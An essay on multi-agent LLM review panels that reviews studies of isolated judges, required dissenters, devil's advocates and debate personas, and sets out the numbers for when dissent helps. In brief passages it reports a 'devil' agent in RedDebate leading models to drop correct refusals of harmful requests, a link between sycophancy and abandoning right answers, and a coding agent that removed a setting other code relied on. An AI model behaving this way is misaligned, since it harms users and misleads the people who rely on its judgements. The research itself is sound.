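Suppose every judge on the payment panel works in isolation, and each prompt also includes an instruction to judge independently. The instruction can't reduce the influence of other verdicts, because the context contains none. The security reviewer also can't set out to make different mistakes from the other judges, because it has no information about which faults they will miss. Nor can it avoid a mistake of its own that it doesn't detect.

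An instruction could still make the verdicts differ, but this is useful only if the verdicts it changes are the wrong ones. Suppose three copies of a judge are right about the same 80% of items and wrong about the rest. Each copy is told to be different and reverses a random tenth of its verdicts. Phi falls from 1 to 0.53 and the effective number of votes rises from 1 to 1.45. But the majority's accuracy falls from 80% to 78.3%, because the copies started with four times as many right verdicts as wrong ones, so random reversals introduce more errors than they correct.

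This argument applies to instructions about attitude, which contain no information about the code. An instruction to work out what happens if a payment succeeds but the confirmation gets lost does contain such information, and it may lead the model to use knowledge it otherwise wouldn't. Detailed instructions more than doubled the share of planted errors that Claude Code found in the astrophysics papers. So some shared errors occur because the model fails to apply what it learned in training, and a good prompt can correct these, though not errors that come from a fact missing from both the weights and the context.

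An experiment could refute the argument. A researcher would run one plain prompt many times on code with known faults and record the faults that every run missed. Several isolated personas would then review the same code, once with an instruction to judge independently and once with an irrelevant sentence of the same length. If the instruction led different personas to find different faults among those missed, without an equal rise in false alarms, the argument would be wrong. The tests of BenchForm's remedies can't settle this, because they measure how a model responds to other agents' answers rather than which errors it makes alone.

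### The cost of isolation

An isolated judge can't be led into a wrong verdict by other judges, but it also can't use their answers to correct its own mistakes. In the tests by Hussain and Nielbo, when a unanimous group was right, models with no special instruction corrected 59.6% of their wrong answers on MMLU, 70.0% on GPQA and 94.3% on SimpleQA.

Voting makes up for part of the loss, because the majority is still right when only one of three isolated judges is wrong. But it can't help when the correct judge is in the minority. If only the security reviewer notices the double charge, the panel approves the change, even though the reviewer might have convinced the other two by showing them the relevant line of code. The loss is likely to be greatest when each judge holds different evidence, as the agents do in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*.

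Qiu and Gill's system solved 82% of the 105 programming tasks with three isolated reviewers and a fourth agent that combined their reviews. It solved 87% with one reviewer and a critic that could answer each other. The difference is about five tasks, and the two procedures also allowed different amounts of revision, so contact between the reviewer and the critic may not explain all of it.

The same interacting pair did worst on a second task, commenting on 100 real code changes. Qiu and Gill scored how well the comments matched those of human reviewers, with 1 as a perfect match. The pair scored 0.457, a single reviewer 0.495, and two isolated reviewers 0.503. Qiu and Gill then changed the prompts so that the critic had to separate objections backed by cited code from other concerns, and the reviewer had to cite code to settle those other concerns. The pair's score rose to 0.533, the highest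 of any procedure they tried. They wrote these rules after studying failures on the same benchmark, so new code changes would be a fairer test.

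## Roles that are required to disagree

In the revised version of Qiu and Gill's code-review system, the critic had to indicate whether it could back an objection with code, but it was free to agree. A developer can go further and require the role to disagree. In the payment panel, the sceptic's prompt might tell it to argue against whatever verdict the others favour. If the senior engineer and the security reviewer have both approved the change, the sceptic then has to argue for refusing it. It might ask what happens when a payment succeeds but the confirmation gets lost. To answer, the other two have to trace the retry, which they may have skipped the first time, and they could find the double charge even if the sceptic hasn't noticed it.

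### What an obligatory objection shows

The weakness of this arrangement is that the sceptic objects whether the verdict is right or wrong. Suppose 80% of the panel's verdicts are right, and a reviewer that is free to agree objects to 60% of the wrong verdicts and 10% of the right ones. If that reviewer objects, the chance that the verdict is wrong rises from 20% to 60%. If a sceptic that has to object does so, the chance is still 20%.

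The content of the objection can still be informative. A sceptic that cites the line causing the double charge gives the developer something to check. If its strongest objection is about variable names, that is weak evidence that the code has no worse fault. But other judges can use this information only if they can tell a strong objection from a weak one. Hao and colleagues found that a plausible false argument was the most persuasive message for all three models they tested.

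A sceptic that always votes to refuse makes the panel stricter without adding any information. Suppose the engineer and the security reviewer are independent and each right 80% of the time, and half of all changes are faulty. With the sceptic voting, the panel approves a change only when both of the others do. It then refuses 96% of the faulty changes but approves just 64% of the sound ones, so it is right 80% of the time. Replacing the sceptic with a third judge like the other two would raise that to 89.6%. A developer who wants the sceptic's objections should therefore leave its vote out of the count.

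### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

A devil's advocate is someone a group appoints to argue against its preferred view. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment that compared devil's advocates with people who really disagree. Each participant believed that three other people were considering the same compensation case. Two of them agreed with the participant that the compensation should be low. In some groups the third argued for a high sum, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The experimenters had scripted all the messages, and the dissenter's arguments were identical in both cases. Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case.

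*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports that in an earlier comparison of devil's advocates with sincere dissenters, the devil's advocate mainly led people to think of further support for their original view. The 2001 study measured the quantity and quality of the solutions that people produced. It included three versions of the devil's advocate: one whose real opinion matched the assigned position, one whose real opinion didn't, and one whose real opinion nobody knew. The sincere dissenter produced better results than all three.

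In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth argues that someone who truly holds a different view stimulates other people's thinking, whereas nobody can properly argue with a person who is pretending. She also says that a single challenge to a unanimous majority frees people to think for themselves, even if the challenger is wrong.

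Because a sincere dissenter helped more than a devil's advocate with the same arguments, the difference must lie in how listeners respond to sincerity. That difference may not carry over to language models. A developer could hide the sceptic's instructions from the other judges, and none of the experiments described here tests whether a model gives an objection less weight when it is told that a prompt required it. The nearest equivalent of a sincere dissenter on a panel is a judge that reached a different verdict in isolation, since its objection at least depended on what it found in the code.

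In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro studied 25 human groups working on a complex planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate took longer but produced better assumptions than groups that used dialectic inquiry, which sets a plan against an opposing one. Because both methods formalise dissent, the result doesn't show how either compares with ordinary discussion.

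AI could remove one drawback of assigning a person to disagree. Han and Martelaro (2026) point out in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* that people argue weakly for positions they don't hold, and that their colleagues may dislike them for constantly objecting. Han and Martelaro had 45 design students draft and revise a proposal for a local government website. Between drafts, one group reviewed its work unaided, one worked through written prompts about conflicts between the site's users, and one received objections from an antagonistic AI agent that followed the same framework as the prompts.

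Both the prompts and the agent led students to reconsider more and make more improvements than unaided review did, so some of the benefit came from the questions and did not require an opponent. Students with the agent generated and discarded more ideas than those with the prompts. The proposals had no correct answer, so the study can't show whether the agent made anyone's judgement more accurate.

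### Critics and advocates in text scoring

In *DEBATE*, Kim, Kim and Yoon (2024) built an early system for scoring machine-written text that included a standing devil's advocate, an agent instructed to criticise the other agents' arguments. This criticism might counter a model's preference for certain kinds of structure or content. They report that the system substantially outperformed earlier methods on two sets of human-rated texts, SummEval and Topical-Chat. The extent of the debate and the agents' personas both affected the results. The earlier methods generally relied on a single agent, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of criticism from that of extra computation.

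*CourtEval* (2025) adds a role that is required to agree. A grader scores the text, a critic attacks the score, a defender supports it, and the grader then scores the text again. This system also substantially outperformed earlier methods on the same two sets. In *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), agents judge whether a summary is faithful to its source, a task in which fluent writing often hides errors. Before the debate starts, the system assigns each agent an opening verdict, regardless of what the agent would have concluded, and makes it find a justification. This ensures that at least one agent argues against a fluent summary, but the opening verdicts are not evidence of whether the summary is faithful, because they are assigned.

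A required objection may also be harder to evaluate than a required defence. In *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini argued about student essays, first as an Advocate presenting an essay's strengths and then as a Skeptic presenting its weaknesses. GPT-5-mini rated the quality of each argument, and the researchers compared these ratings with GPT-4o-mini's confidence, measured by the probabilities it had given to the words it wrote.

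The model's confidence was a better guide to the quality of the Advocate's arguments than the Skeptic's. The rank correlations on the two sets of essays were 0.38 and 0.32 for the Advocate, compared with 0.21 and 0.20 for the Skeptic. Confidence also identified serious failures, such as invented evidence, more reliably in the Advocate's arguments. A developer who filtered arguments by confidence would therefore filter the objections less reliably than the praise. However, the Skeptic always spoke second, so the order may explain some of the difference. The figures for both roles are also somewhat inflated, because Keramati and colleagues report the best of many confidence measures in each case. They did not examine whether the debate improved the essays' final scores.

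### The Catfish Agent

In *Silence is Not Consensus*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) designed a dissenter for clinical questions that adjusts to the case and may decline to object. They call it the Catfish Agent, after the story that a catfish in a tank of sardines keeps the sardines moving. It is meant to break what they call silent agreement, in which agents settle on an answer without real discussion.

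A moderator first rates each question as basic, intermediate or advanced. On a basic question, the moderator drafts an answer, and the Catfish Agent comments only if it finds a meaningful gap in the reasoning. On an intermediate question, the agent joins a group of specialists who have already answered separately. It objects mildly if they are starting to agree on little evidence, and strongly if they have agreed quickly and uncritically. On an advanced question, the agent moves between several teams and chooses its own medical speciality. In one published case, it challenged the first team's treatment plan and declined to challenge the second's.

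The researchers removed parts of the design to see what each contributed. The table shows results for GPT-4o on a hard subset of MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

| Version | Right answers | Silent agreement on intermediate questions |
|---|---|---|
| No Catfish Agent | 36% | 61.8% |
| Advising the moderator only | 39% | 51.5% |
| In the team only | 44% | 33.3% |
| Both, with a neutral tone | 45% | 23.3% |
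| Both, with an adjusted tone | 50% | 17.1% |

Accuracy rose by 14 percentage points, but the versions did not use the same amount of computation. Each challenge leads to further replies, whereas a team that silently agrees stops early. A fair control would have a neutral agent ask the team to check its answer on the same occasions and at the same length. The number of questions the moderator rated as intermediate also ranged from 30 to 43, which suggests considerable variation from run to run.

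The team without a dissenter was also a low baseline. It did slightly worse than GPT-4o working alone and reasoning step by step, which answered 39% of the questions correctly. AFlow, a system that searches automatically for an effective workflow, reached 48%.

Silence may not have been the main cause of the errors. In MedAgents, one of two older systems the researchers examined, silent agreement preceded 61.9% of the wrong answers on MedQA but 64.0% of all answers, so silent answers were no more likely to be wrong than discussed ones. In the other system, MDAgents, silence preceded 68.1% of wrong answers and 61.0% of all answers, so silent answers were somewhat more likely to be wrong.

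### How often a dissenter has to be right

The break-even condition for revised verdicts also applies to dissenters. To improve the accuracy of a panel that is right 80% of the time, a dissenter has to correct wrong verdicts at more than four times the rate at which it corrupts right ones. For a panel that is right 90% of the time, the ratio has to exceed nine. Suppose a dissenter leads a panel to correct 40% of its wrong verdicts and spoil 8% of its right ones. The panel's accuracy rises by 1.6 points if it started at 80%, but falls by 3.2 points if it started at 90%.

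The clinical questions were a much easier test for a dissenter. At 36% accuracy the required ratio is only 0.56, so even an agent that spoiled right answers more readily than it corrected wrong ones could have helped. If revised answers account for the whole rise from 36% to 50%, the Catfish Agent may have corrected 22% of the wrong answers and spoiled none of the right ones. It may equally have corrected half of the wrong answers and spoiled half of the right ones. On a panel that starts at 80%, the first pair of rates would add about four points and the second would subtract 30. A gain on questions that models usually get wrong therefore doesn't show whether the same dissenter would improve a good panel.

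### Varying how agreeable the debaters are

*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a comparison with equal computation. The researchers wrote prompts for eight levels of agreeableness. The least agreeable persona was a troublemaker that reasons independently and is willing to disagree, and the most agreeable was a peacemaker that seeks harmony even if that makes it less accurate. The baseline was the same debate without these personas, with the same number of agents and rounds. The troublemaker is a milder role than a devil's advocate because it may agree when it finds the other answer convincing.

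Two copies of Qwen3-32B debated multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge for five rounds. Their accuracy ranged from 81.98% to 83.87% across 45 combinations of personas, compared with 83.62% without personas. Two peacemakers had the lowest accuracy. The best combination gained a quarter of a percentage point, which could be due to chance because the researchers picked it after seeing the results. One copy of Qwen answering alone was right 85.50% of the time, more often than any of the debating pairs.

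Personas mattered more when Qwen debated Llama 3.3 70B. On the same questions, accuracy ranged from 78.95% to 82.06% across persona combinations, with a baseline of 81.00%. On a harder set covering many academic subjects, the best and worst combinations for this pair were 5.9 points apart. In debates where a separate judge chose between the answers, changing the judge's agreeableness made little difference.

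Yao, Shang and colleagues recommend mixing peacemakers with troublemakers. But the best result for Qwen and Llama on the everyday questions came from two troublemakers, so the results support removing very agreeable personas more than they support any particular mix. The researchers also found a correlation of 0.90 between how sycophantic a debater was and how often it abandoned right answers. Part of this correlation comes from how sycophancy was measured, because the model that scored it looked for answers that had changed to match another agent's.

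### Objections that damage good work

An agent that must attack every answer will also attack correct ones. This was one explanation for why MARS was less accurate with aggressive reviewers, and a strict judge had a similar effect on scores in Song and colleagues' discussions. In *RedDebate*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2025) compared an agent that always objects with a milder opponent. Their agents responded to harmful requests and revised their responses over three rounds. In one form of debate, a "devil" rejected each response whether or not it was safe, while an "angel" supported it. In another, a "Socratic" agent asked for evidence, examples and clarification. The table shows the percentage of unsafe responses from two groups of three small models.

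| Procedure | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| One response, no revision | 38.7 | 44.4 |
| Revision alone | 32.9 | 37.0 |
| Debate without special roles | 28.8 | 34.7 |
| Debate with devil and angel | 24.9 | 36.4 |
| Debate with Socratic agent | 21.0 | 28.9 |

Adding the devil and the angel helped the first group and slightly harmed the second, but the Socratic agent gave the best result in both. In the first group, the devil and angel debates also turned more safe responses into unsafe ones than any other form of debate. An agent that has correctly refused a request may drop its refusal when the devil rejects that refusal.

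GPT-4o-mini played the Socratic agent, while the small models played the devil and the angel, so the roles were not the only difference. The Socratic agent still helped when a weaker open model replaced GPT-4o-mini. Asad and colleagues also compared the Socratic debates with procedures that used similar or greater computation. Generating five separate responses from each model in the second group used more tokens than the debates, yet an average of 42.7% of those responses were unsafe. The researchers made no such comparison for the devil, so its gain in the first group may have come partly from the additional exchanges.

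Qiu and Gill found a different cause of over-correction in a test on 500 real software issues. In one issue, a user wanted a new option for writing tables. The coding agent working alone made a 24-line change that passed the tests. With a reviewer and a critic added, the reviewer asked what would happen if somebody called a related reading function separately. The critic could have challenged this speculation as irrelevant but did not, so the coding agent added a new function, removed a setting that other code relied on, and failed the tests. The fault in this case was too little opposition from the critic.

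The critic succeeded in another case, where clearing a chart made hidden labels reappear. The agent working alone restored the labels' settings after the program erased them, and the reviewer at first made the same mistake. The critic objected, and the agent then stopped the program from erasing the settings. This fix was the only one of three solutions that passed.

Overall, the version with a reviewer and a critic solved 75.2% of the issues, compared with 71.6% for the agent alone and 72.6% for MARS with its isolated reviewers. But it used about 4.5 times as many tokens as the agent alone, and Qiu and Gill didn't give that agent the same number of tokens for further attempts. The critic was also free to agree, so these results support adding a second check more than requiring disagreement.

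### An adversary with no effect on the text

A required dissenter can also fail by changing nothing. In *Can AI agents make law?* (Ricaud and Galushko, 2026), a single model played every member of each assembly that drafted a constitution for AI agents. Six model families produced 40 constitutions, with 627 clauses in total. Half of the assemblies included an adversary called the Hegemon, alongside personas such as an idealist, a pragmatist and a libertarian.

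The Hegemon was the largest source of opposition, voting against 25.4% of provisions overall and 94% in the Z-AI family. Yet the constitutions covered the same mix of themes with or without it, and they were equally far from existing human law. One possible explanation is that a single vote could not defeat a provision. The study had no right answers to compare the constitutions with, so it can't show whether the assemblies were wise to ignore the Hegemon. Its measures could also have missed changes in the wording of individual clauses.

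In two of the six families, Mistral and Elephant, the Hegemon never voted against anything. Its first proposals, written before the debate, already looked like those of the cooperative personas. Social pressure therefore can't explain the failure, since the model had not adopted the role before the debate began. A developer who adds a devil's advocate should check that it objects, because approval from one that never does would look like unusually strong support.

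The order in which the personas spoke affected the text more clearly than the opposition did. The digital rights expert always spoke first, because the program loaded the personas alphabetically, and it supplied 36% of the clauses that Ricaud and Galushko could trace to a persona. Most of the other personas supplied about 15% each.

### When to call for dissent

Requiring dissent on every item is the simplest rule, but it uses the most compute and challenges every correct verdict. A developer could instead call on the dissenter only when the panel agrees early, as the Catfish Agent does when it adjusts its challenges. Whether this helps depends partly on how independent the judges are. If three judges are independent and each is right 80% of the time, their unanimous verdicts are right 64 times as often as they are wrong. To improve accuracy, a dissenter that challenges only those verdicts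 must correct wrong ones at more than 64 times the rate at which it overturns right ones. If the judges are copies that always err together, it must still correct wrong verdicts at more than four times the rate at which it overturns right ones.

Requiring dissent whenever a panel agrees makes most sense when the panel's agreement is poor evidence that it is right, which may be the case for several personas on one model. The nine models in Kohli's main test were right in 90.9% of their unanimous verdicts, so a dissenter would challenge about ten correct verdicts for every wrong one. But developers are least likely to notice errors that are unanimous, so it is still worth checking for them sometimes.

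Requiring checkable evidence reduces this conflict because it directly lowers the corruption rate. The sceptic can look for faults in every approved change, but it can overturn an approval only by producing a failing test or a line of code that contradicts the approval. This check will usually rule out an invented fault. The critic performed better on code comments when Qiu and Gill added their rules, which follow this principle. But some sound objections, such as that the code will be hard to maintain, have no quick test, and a person would have to assess those.

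No experiment described here compares the three rules on the same items with equal computation. Such an experiment would also need to include a panel that receives only a neutral request to check its verdict, and to report the correction and corruption rates separately. Until then, a developer can at least let the sceptic report that it found nothing. Its objections would then depend on the code, and a lack of objections would be some evidence that the approval was right.
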